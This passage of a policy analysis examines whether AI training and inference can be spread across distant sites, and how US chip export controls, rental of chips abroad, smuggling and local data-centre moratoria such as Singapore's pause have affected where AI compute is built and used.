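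From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and that fast growth could continue for three to six years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because at 20-fold growth a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would be almost 100 times the size of Grok 4's, and still about 16 times as large as the biggest internet run. Under either estimate, open networks would not catch up this decade.

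The runs published in 2026 suggest that growth has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. Growth of 20-fold a year would put the record at about 10^25 operations by December 2026. The trend is based on very few projects, so a single large run could change this conclusion, but Pluralis-8B and the run presented in September were both much smaller than Covenant-72B.

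Open networks could still produce capable models without reaching the frontier. Each year, better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so Epoch AI expects these models to be not very far behind the best ones. A rule that relied on finding large data centres would miss these models.

Large companies such as Google don't have the same supply problem. Epoch AI considers frontier companies unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres. That could change if a government capped the size of sites or refused permits for new fibre between them. Llama 4 Behemoth, the two-trillion-parameter model in the transatlantic example, would take about 18 seconds per step. If its developer synchronised every 30 steps and used 4-bit numbers, each site would have to send 8 trillion bits every nine minutes, or about 15 Gbps. That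 is less than a hundredth of the bandwidth needed to send full 16-bit gradients at every step. This assumes DiLoCo works at this size, but the models in Google's published tests were more than 150 times smaller.

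## How far from its users can a model run?

Low-communication training makes distance tolerable by reducing the very large amount of data that training exchanges. Inference hardly needs this reduction, because little data passes between a user and a model.

*GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026), a method for estimating the carbon emissions of AI requests served from abroad, assumes prompts of 10 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and answers of 100 to 4,000 tokens. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so even the longest of these answers is only about 16 kilobytes. But a model performs roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 100 trillion operations to write 500 tokens, or 2 kilobytes.

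Transport also adds very little to the price. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists the company's coding model at $2.50 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer costs about an eighth of a cent. Sending it at the usual cloud price of 9 cents per gigabyte adds about 0.014%. Transport would have to cost more than $60 per gigabyte to raise the price of the answer by 10%.

### The time that distance adds

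Suppose a user is 10,000 kilometres from the data centre, a little less than the distance from London to Singapore. A signal in fibre takes at least 50 milliseconds each way, or 100 milliseconds for the round trip. A model that writes 50 to 100 tokens per second needs 5 to 10 seconds for a 500-token answer, so the distance adds 1% to 2% to the wait. If the round trip took twice the minimum, as it did in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, it would add 2% to 4%.

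The effect is larger when the computation is short or when the user's machine and the model have to exchange many messages in turn:

total time = computing time + (number of round trips × time per round trip)

The table applies this to several uses, with round figures for the computing times and 100 milliseconds per round trip.

| Use | Computing time | Round trips | Added by 10,000 km | Increase |
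|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot correcting its balance | 0.02 seconds | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 500% |
| Spoken reply | 0.3 seconds | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 33% |
| 200 short calls in sequence | 40 seconds | 200 | 20 seconds | 50% |
| Written answer of 500 tokens | 5–10 seconds | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 1–2% |
| Agent on a long task | 8 hours | 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.3% |
| Overnight batch of documents | 8 hours | 1 | 0.1 seconds | Under 0.001% |

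A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. Sending a signal 2,000 kilometres and back would take all of that time, leaving none for computation. The corrections therefore have to be computed on the robot or close to it, although a distant model could still plan the robot's next task.

The short calls might come from an agent (a model that carries out a task by taking actions) that runs on a distant server and edits files on the user's laptop. The agent has to wait for the result of each action before choosing the next. The developer can avoid most of the delay by copying the files to a computer beside the server, as long as the user allows them to leave the laptop.

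### Inference as movable electricity demand

If the location of a computation matters little to the user, the operator can choose it for other reasons. In *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, Luo and Yang (2026) treat this as a way to shift electricity use between regions without transmitting electricity. They simulated ten locations, including Virginia, Frankfurt, Dubai and Beijing, using published network delays between Microsoft's cloud regions. Each task goes to the location with the best combination of electricity price, carbon emissions, delay and moving costs, among those where the task can finish within its time limit.

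The simulation divides inference into four classes. The last column of the table gives the share of each class sent to places chosen mainly for their energy.

| Class | Example | Time limit | Share sent to energy-rich places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Live chat, coding assistant | 0.1–0.3 seconds | About 0% |
| B | Ordinary questions and answers | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 13% |
| C | Background agents | 5–60 seconds | 69% |
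| D | Offline batches | Minutes to hours | 79% |

Almost 99% of class A stayed local. Overall, about 38% of the electricity demand moved, but this cut the electricity bill by only about 10%. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of compute, the saving is about 1% of that cost. An operator would therefore lose little if a rule forced it to run all its inference near its users, as long as there was room for the chips there.

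Data centers near users often lack room to expand, and this is a stronger reason to move than the price of electricity. TeleGeography's *What to Know About the Cloud and Data Centers in 2026* reports that developers are turning from Northern Virginia to places such as West Texas and Columbus, Ohio, for power and land, not for low latency. The simulation doesn't cover the choice of where to build, because it takes locations and their capacity as given.

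The movable share is also uncertain. Luo and Yang assumed the mix of workloads instead of measuring it, and they left out laws that require data to stay in a country. Long conversations are harder to move than single questions because the chips hold intermediate results from the earlier text, which another site would have to recompute or copy. When Luo and Yang raised such costs, the share that moved fell from 38% to 29%.

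### Training that resembles inference

Reinforcement learning makes part of training movable too. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Researchers call the attempts rollouts. In a simple version of a common method, the score of each rollout counts relative to the others in its group:

advantage = score of the rollout − average score of the group

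If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The machines that generate rollouts don't need to communicate with one another. Each one needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text. A smaller group of machines updates the model, and these work better close together because they exchange gradients.

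*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind by the company Prime Intellect, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. The rollouts came from machines that contributors ran around the world, more than 800 of them according to Epoch AI. At each step, the machines made a total of 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, all 4,096 would come to about 160 megabytes of text. The weights, which had to be sent to every machine, were 62 gigabytes.

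Delivering the weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The trainer didn't wait, because it learned from rollouts produced by an older version of the model, usually two steps behind. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rollouts up to four steps old did no visible harm. In the version of the run with shorter answers, enough checked rollouts were ready about 22 minutes after each delivery. Each training step also took about 22 minutes, so the trainer's chips were rarely idle.

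Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model, so more than 80% of the run's computation happened on scattered machines. The finished model scored only slightly higher than the starting model, rising from 76.6% to 78.8% on a mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, and it got worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning the starting model had already undergone. The run is therefore better evidence about whether training can be spread out this way than about how much it improves a model. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

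A commercial run gives stronger evidence. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained a trillion-parameter model that scored 61.3% on the company's own coding benchmark, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%). The training job used chips in three regions, and clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts. After each step, the trainer uploaded only the changes in the weights, a few gigabytes, to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them. Five gigabytes take 40 seconds over a 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) link, while a full terabyte of weights would take more than two hours.

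The changes are small because reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights only slightly at each step, and most adjustments disappear when the weights are rounded to the 16-bit form that the rollout machines use. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo et al., 2026) found that only about 1% to 3% of the 16-bit weights differ after a step. A 16-bit weight near 0.6, for example, can change only in steps of about 0.004, so an adjustment of a millionth is lost. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which small adjustments accumulate until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight. The method sends every change in the 16-bit weights exactly, so it loses no information, unlike the compression in low-communication pretraining.

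For a model with 8 billion parameters, sending only the changes to the weights made each transfer 79 times smaller. Sending all the weights over a 1 Gbps link takes 128 seconds, longer than the 45 seconds needed to generate the rollouts. Sending the changes would take less than 2 seconds. In tests with models of up to 14 billion parameters and as many as four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, training came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single site. It also produced 21% to 59% more tokens per dollar than reserved clusters, because chips with ordinary network connections are cheaper to rent.

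### How much compute goes into rollouts

Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the best measurements come from smaller ones. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the development of Olmo 3, an open model family. The stages specific to reasoning took only about 8% of the chip-hours for the final version of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and earlier training took nearly all the rest. Within the reasoning stages, generating rollouts used 87% of the energy, and the trainer's chips spent about three quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

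The share is much higher at Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that training after the initial stage took more compute than the initial stage. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the compute. This figure includes some conventional training, and Cursor started from another company's model, so a developer training a model from scratch would probably have a lower share.

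Two other studies suggest that the share grows with scale and with longer answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. That model is tiny, and in larger models more reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70% of the compute in reinforcement learning when answers run to 16,000 tokens. Cursor's rollouts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

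Much of the remaining research compute goes into experiments. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours, not counting the generation of training data. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate that final training runs made up 10% to 23% of spending on research compute at three major AI companies. Separate experiments don't exchange gradients with one another, so a developer can run them at different sites.

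*ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts on chips already serving users, and uses more of the chips' capacity when user demand is low. An inspector who found such a chip generating text could not easily tell whether the text was for a user or for training the next model.

### East Data, West Computing

China has tested on a large scale whether compute can be far from its users. Its government steers data centres away from the crowded eastern cities towards regions with spare land and surplus wind and solar power. It named this policy "East Data, West Computing" in 2021, according to The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, though building in the west had begun earlier. The policy also aims to develop poorer areas, such as Guizhou province in the southwest, where Huawei has its largest data centre.

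The business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising BloombergNEF research, reports that the plan divides work among eight national hubs by how quickly each task needs a response. Eastern hubs are to handle tasks such as guiding driverless vehicles, while western hubs take data storage and model training. More than half of China's data centre projects are now in the north and northwest, and BloombergNEF expects these regions to have about a third of the country's working data centre capacity by 2030. The AI developers DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centres of at least 1 gigawatt there.

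Other companies have been slower to move. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* argues that the policy was always meant to add to the existing geography, not transform it. It cites a March 2026 report in a newspaper under China's industry ministry, which found that many eastern firms resist moving their work because of latency. Some western hubs also still have mostly general-purpose computers, which are of little use for AI.

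An extra 1,000 kilometres delays a chatbot's answer by 10 milliseconds, which users would not notice. But ordinary business software may query a database a hundred times in sequence to complete one action, so the same distance would add a second. This may explain why eastern firms are reluctant to use distant data centres while AI developers are not.

Observers disagree about how full China's western data centres are. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of capacity across China and rejects the common belief that much of it stands empty. It also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, which makes any national utilisation rate doubtful. The government seems worried about overbuilding. China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) reports that the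 hubs have strict utilisation targets and that large projects now need national approval before construction. Even if many data centres were empty, the cause might be unsuitable chips or weak demand rather than distance from users.

### Who would pay for distance

A rule that kept compute far from users would mainly affect voice assistants, robots and software that makes many short calls. Written answers and long-running agents would work almost as well as before. Companies that sell the affected products might earn less and so have less to spend on research. If the rule allowed it, companies would put copies of their models near the users who needed fast responses, which would spread chips over more places.

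Longer delays would have little effect on frontier research, because rollouts, synthetic data generation and most experiments can wait seconds or even minutes for data to arrive. A charge on data transfers would also add little to the budget of a company training a frontier model. At $60 per gigabyte, sending a five-gigabyte update to another region would cost $300, so a run with 1,000 updates would cost $300,000 for each region.

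Requiring permission for each transfer could have a much larger effect. A foreign cluster that generates rollouts needs new weights after every step or every few steps, so a licence that took a week each time would make the cluster nearly useless for reinforcement learning. The developer could still generate rollouts at home, which for an American company means in the country with about 72% of the world's AI compute.

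## What happened when governments restricted the movement of chips and access to compute?

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether restricting the movement of chips slows AI development. The test is imperfect because American officials wanted to hold back one country rather than AI as a whole, and they repeatedly changed the rules. Most of the rules have restricted chips. One would also have restricted model weights, and in June 2026 the government briefly restricted the use of two finished models. Sending training data abroad and renting chips there have remained mostly legal.

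### A limit on the links between chips

The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Its first rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds at once. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance:

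performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China.

BIS included link speed because chips with fast links are especially suited to being joined together in data centres, according to Fortune (2023). A chip with slower links calculates as fast as before but waits longer for the others. If the chips don't compute while they wait:

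time per step = computing time + (data to exchange ÷ link speed)

A training step that spends 90 milliseconds computing and 10 milliseconds exchanging data at 900 gigabytes per second would take 12.5% longer at 400 gigabytes per second, because the exchange would take 22.5 milliseconds. The rule therefore worked like a transport cost on data moving between chips in the same server, the shortest distance data travels between chips in training.

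Nvidia quickly designed chips to fit under the limit. Euronews (2022) reported in November that at least two Chinese server makers were already offering the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. The table gives performance scores calculated from Nvidia's specifications. It also includes the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market.

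| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | Not until April 2025 |

### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-documented case of training under the link limit. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The full training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and test runs.

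*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company worked around the slower links. It avoided tensor parallelism in training because that method requires chips to exchange data within every layer. V3 spreads the 256 experts in a layer over eight servers and sends each token to eight experts, which could all be on different servers. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which halves the maximum time spent sending it between servers. Within a server, the chips then pass the token along their own links, which are still about four times as fast as the network between servers.

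DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that nearly all of the communication between servers happened while the chips were computing. The communication took about as long as the computing, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the training time.

The US rule limited only the links between chips, while DeepSeek's heaviest traffic ran over the network between servers. DeepSeek would have had much of the same problem with H100s on the same network, so the export controls don't explain all of its engineering.

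Up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication. Even if H100s had needed none of their units for this, which is unlikely, DeepSeek's main 54-day training run would have finished only about eight days sooner. The time engineers spent on the new methods may have been a larger setback, but DeepSeek did not publish that figure.

The link limit could have restricted some kinds of inference on later hardware more than it restricted this training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that a model of this kind has a theoretical maximum speed of 67 tokens per second over the network that DeepSeek used, compared with about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia rack that joins 72 chips with fast links.

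### Why BIS rewrote the rule

BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that BIS had dropped link speed as a test. A performance score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence.

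A buyer might have avoided that threshold by using many small chips instead of a few large ones, so BIS added a second test:

performance density = performance score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip that scores at least 1,600 also needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia divided it into four separate chips, each would score just under 4,000 but still have a density of about 19, so each would still need a licence.

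Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the new rule. It has 15% of the H100's computing performance, but Nvidia could give it full-speed links because the rule no longer counted link speed. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together these chips had the computing performance of about 220,000 H100s, so China paid $82,000 per H100-equivalent, or 2.4 times the H100's price at release. This figure overstates the added cost, because the H20's large, fast memory makes it better at inference than its computing performance alone would indicate. Still, the restriction added far more to the price of compute than air freight would. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip.

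### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the movement of AI compute almost worldwide. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would also have been the first US export control on model weights.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies and chip-making partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could import none. Each country in the middle tier, which covered most of the world, could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, plus small orders that did not count towards the limit. A local company that met strict security conditions could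 apply to build up to 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their compute in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and the 18 favoured countries combined. They could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have had up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia.

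This was probably the closest any government has come to requiring AI compute to be geographically concentrated. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, infers that one of the rule's aims was to keep the training of large frontier models in the United States and among trusted partners. But the rule concentrated compute by country and did nothing to reduce the number of sites. A company could have met the 50% requirement with a single campus in Texas or with a hundred data centres across the United States.

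Supporters could argue that country caps were easier to enforce than checks on every buyer, and that sending fewer chips to the countries smugglers used would leave fewer to divert to China. CSIS notes that the location requirements were close to the existing pattern, since more than half of AI data centre capacity was already in the United States. The requirements would have forced few companies to move existing chips, and would mostly have limited later growth abroad.

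Malaysia was on course to have the third-largest data centre capacity in the world by 2026, and Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put the company over the 7% limit. Epoch AI estimated that a single site in Johor held 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, more than five times Malaysia's basic allocation. The fixed cap would also have become tighter each year relative to the growing size of frontier clusters.

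The main objections were political. Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier despite being NATO allies, and Rhodium Group points out that the tiers divided the European Union's single market. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might work together to build an alternative to American technology, or rely more on open models, since the rule exempted published weights. But these countries had no quick substitute for American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

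The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The rule therefore provides no evidence about how much such caps slow AI.

BIS promised a replacement rule, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted that the earlier controls would stay in force. In the meantime, BIS issued guidance that included a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls, and another about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025).

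The larger change was that the US government moved from general caps on compute exports to deals with individual governments, using access to compute as a bargaining tool. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), also from a Washington think tank, describes a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were all B200s, one year's imports would equal about 1.1 million H100s. Under the old rule, a security-approved Emirati company could have built up less than a third of that by the end of 2027.

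### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. By 2023 BIS had seen reports that some were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. The October 2023 rule therefore required a licence to send restricted chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were delivered elsewhere. It did not stop a Malaysian or Singaporean company from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese customer.

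ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used this option on a large scale. CSIS cites a forecast that the company would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If all of that capacity powered chips as efficient as those at the largest American sites, it would support almost 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Smaller companies have found the data easy to move. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding at least 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to bring the finished model home. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. The engineers didn't need to fly the data there, since a 10-gigabit link could have carried 80 terabytes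 in about 18 hours.

US law restricts this kind of renting only in certain cases. For example, a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer is training a model for a foreign military intelligence service. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use as it does for exports. The bill still needed the Senate's approval to become law.

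Renting chips abroad lets Chinese developers use more compute than export controls would otherwise allow, but it leaves Washington more able to interrupt that use. A cloud company in Malaysia depends on American suppliers for its next chips and can close a customer's account in minutes. The United States has no comparable way to turn off chips in a data centre in China. A ban on renting could lead some customers to buy smuggled chips instead, which are harder to detect and cut off.

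### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, or roughly as much as xAI had. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000, though courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, which is well inside Epoch AI's range.

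Several known schemes were very large. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Other sellers dealt in much smaller quantities. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough for research but not for a frontier training run.

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as the manufacturer charges. If a third of China's compute carried this markup and the rest sold at ordinary prices, the average price would rise by 17% to 33%. A smuggled H100 could cost less per unit of computing performance than a legal H20, which helps to explain the demand. Selling the chips is legal within China, so sellers there can advertise more openly than the people who smuggle them out of other countries.

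Controls that buyers can evade by paying more act partly as a tax, except that the extra money goes to smugglers instead of the government. They also lead some owners to conceal their compute, so it is harder for a government to find out where the world's AI chips are now than it was in 2022.

### The models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls on two American models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Mythos 5 and a publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Commerce Department acted on 12 June, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

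OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Just Security notes that the president's executive order on frontier models that month did not create compulsory licensing, and could not have done so without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. The Commerce Department used its existing export powers to get a similar result in Anthropic's case. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

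The June action was by far the fastest of these restrictions. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls or rents, so it could withdraw them everywhere at once. The same order would have had little effect on DeepSeek's V3, because its weights are public.

The withdrawal delayed customers' access by 19 days, but it did not necessarily delay AI development by as much. An export control on a finished model restricts who may use it but does not by itself stop the developer from training the next one. The effect on development could be larger if a company expected long or unpredictable delays to every release, because it would have less reason to invest. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticised the process as "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Stratfor warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors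 sell their models.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The clearest apparent effect of the controls is that China has less compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and the controls plainly contributed to that gap. China bought H800s and H20s in large numbers while it could, and buyers are unlikely to have paid smugglers so much if they could have bought the same chips legally.

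But the United States would probably have had a large lead anyway. Other countries, excluding China, have only about 18% of the world's AI compute between them, even though most of them could buy American chips freely for most of the period. American companies started earlier and have more money to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The controls may have caused some of that difference, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers.

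Another part of the compute gap comes from restrictions on making chips. Chinese manufacturers can't buy the most advanced ASML machines, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI compute to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Even if the United States let Chinese companies buy any finished chip, these limits on domestic production would remain.

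Advance notice also weakened the controls. Rhodium Group notes that the press reported on the memory restrictions six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. BIS had rejected a six-month delay for its 2022 rule to prevent such stockpiling.

Chinese models trail American ones by much less in capability than China trails the United States in compute. According to CNAS, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. In late 2026 the best openly released Chinese models were still only months behind the best public American ones.

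A short lag does not prove that the controls failed, because a large shortage of compute can correspond to a small difference in time. CNAS cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months, which is equivalent to 1.5 doublings of compute a year. The compute in frontier training runs has itself grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If a follower's compute and algorithms improve at the same rates as the leader's:

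lag in years = log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ 3.8

For a sevenfold difference in compute, this gives a lag of about nine months. If China would have had a third as much compute as the United States without the controls, the lag would have been five months, so the controls would account for four of the nine months. The one-third figure is an assumption, and national totals are a poor guide to how much compute individual developers have. But the calculation shows how a large gap in compute can coexist with a small gap in capability.

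The actual lag also depends on things that chip controls don't affect. CNAS reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek used know-how from OpenAI, perhaps by training R1 on o1's answers, a technique called distillation. Model answers and published research can easily be sent across borders. A Chinese developer that uses them could therefore be closer behind than its compute suggests, while a less skilled developer with the same chips would be further behind.

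The controls may also have encouraged some of the efficiency gains that partly offset them. DeepSeek had a strong reason to use its H800s well, and it published many of its methods, so competitors with more compute can use them too. Rhodium Group argues that such methods make large amounts of compute more valuable rather than replacing it. DeepSeek said its limited access to chips was a significant obstacle.

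CSIS thought in early 2025 that the chip shortage affected China most in running models for users and in letting models reason for longer. Comparing model release dates doesn't show this, because a company can match a rival's best model and still have too few chips to serve many customers or run many experiments.

China's experience is also only a rough guide to how much similar restrictions would slow the leading developers. DeepSeek knew that a model like o1 was possible and had some idea of how to build one. The leading developers have no one ahead of them to learn from, so the same proportional cut in compute might delay the frontier more than it delayed China.

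## What happens when places refuse new data centres?

A city or state can't stop chip shipments the way export controls do, but it can refuse the land, permits or grid connection that a data centre needs. Several places have done so since 2019, mostly to protect their electricity and water supplies. A refusal slows AI only if companies don't build the same capacity elsewhere at about the same time, so measuring its effect requires figures from other places too.

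### Singapore and Johor

In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved data centres with 768 megawatts of IT capacity on state land, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years. In *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, the trade minister, Chan (2021), gave this rapid growth as the reason for a temporary pause, which the government had announced to the industry in 2019. The government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped new development on state land that companies already held.

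The pause took years to affect Singapore's capacity. Sites with earlier approval kept opening until 2022, according to the property consultancy JLL, and Meta's was due in 2023. The next trade minister, Gan (2022), told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on data centres* that the country had about 1,000 megawatts in 2021. EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third* put the total at 1,400 megawatts in May 2024, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Growth then seems to have slowed sharply, because in February 2026 the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), still described the total as just "exceeding" 1,400 megawatts.

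By then the government was approving data centres again, but in small amounts. It provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators in July 2023, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centres when the pause began. The table combines Singapore's official figures with estimates for Johor from Mah's *Johor*, AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) and Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). The Johor estimates come from different research firms, so small differences between years mean little.

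| Year | Singapore (megawatts) | Johor (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 1,000 | 10 |
| 2023 | – | 94 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 397 |
| 2026 | Over 1,400 | 1,110 |

Singapore had been approving about 154 megawatts a year before the pause, so three more years at that pace would have added about 460 megawatts. If each data centre took around two years to build, most of that capacity would have opened by 2024, when Johor reached 397 megawatts. Johor has since added another 700 megawatts. On these figures, total building in the two places did not fall, though much of it moved to Johor and some may have come a year or so late.

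The pause was only one cause of Johor's growth. AMRO, a regional economic research body, also lists cheap electricity, plentiful water, tax breaks and Malaysia's appeal to American and Chinese companies. In 2023 Malaysia introduced a fast track that cut the wait for power from three or four years to as little as 12 months, according to Mah. Most of Johor's capacity opened after Singapore started accepting applications again, during a worldwide boom in demand for AI. At DayOne's Nusajaya campus, for example, builders began clearing land only in June 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that the campus has 584,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as in January 2026.

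Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes Johor as a $35 billion beneficiary of Singapore's pause. This probably overstates the pause's effect, since some of the investment would have gone to Malaysia anyway.

Johor itself has begun to refuse projects, rejecting up to 30% of new applications in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. Operators of its 19 working data centres requested 73 million litres of water a day and received 21 million, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*. Some of the demand is moving again. Yaacob cites a consultancy's finding that Thailand and Indonesia are taking excess demand from established hubs, and Thailand had 859 megawatts under construction in the first half of 2026.

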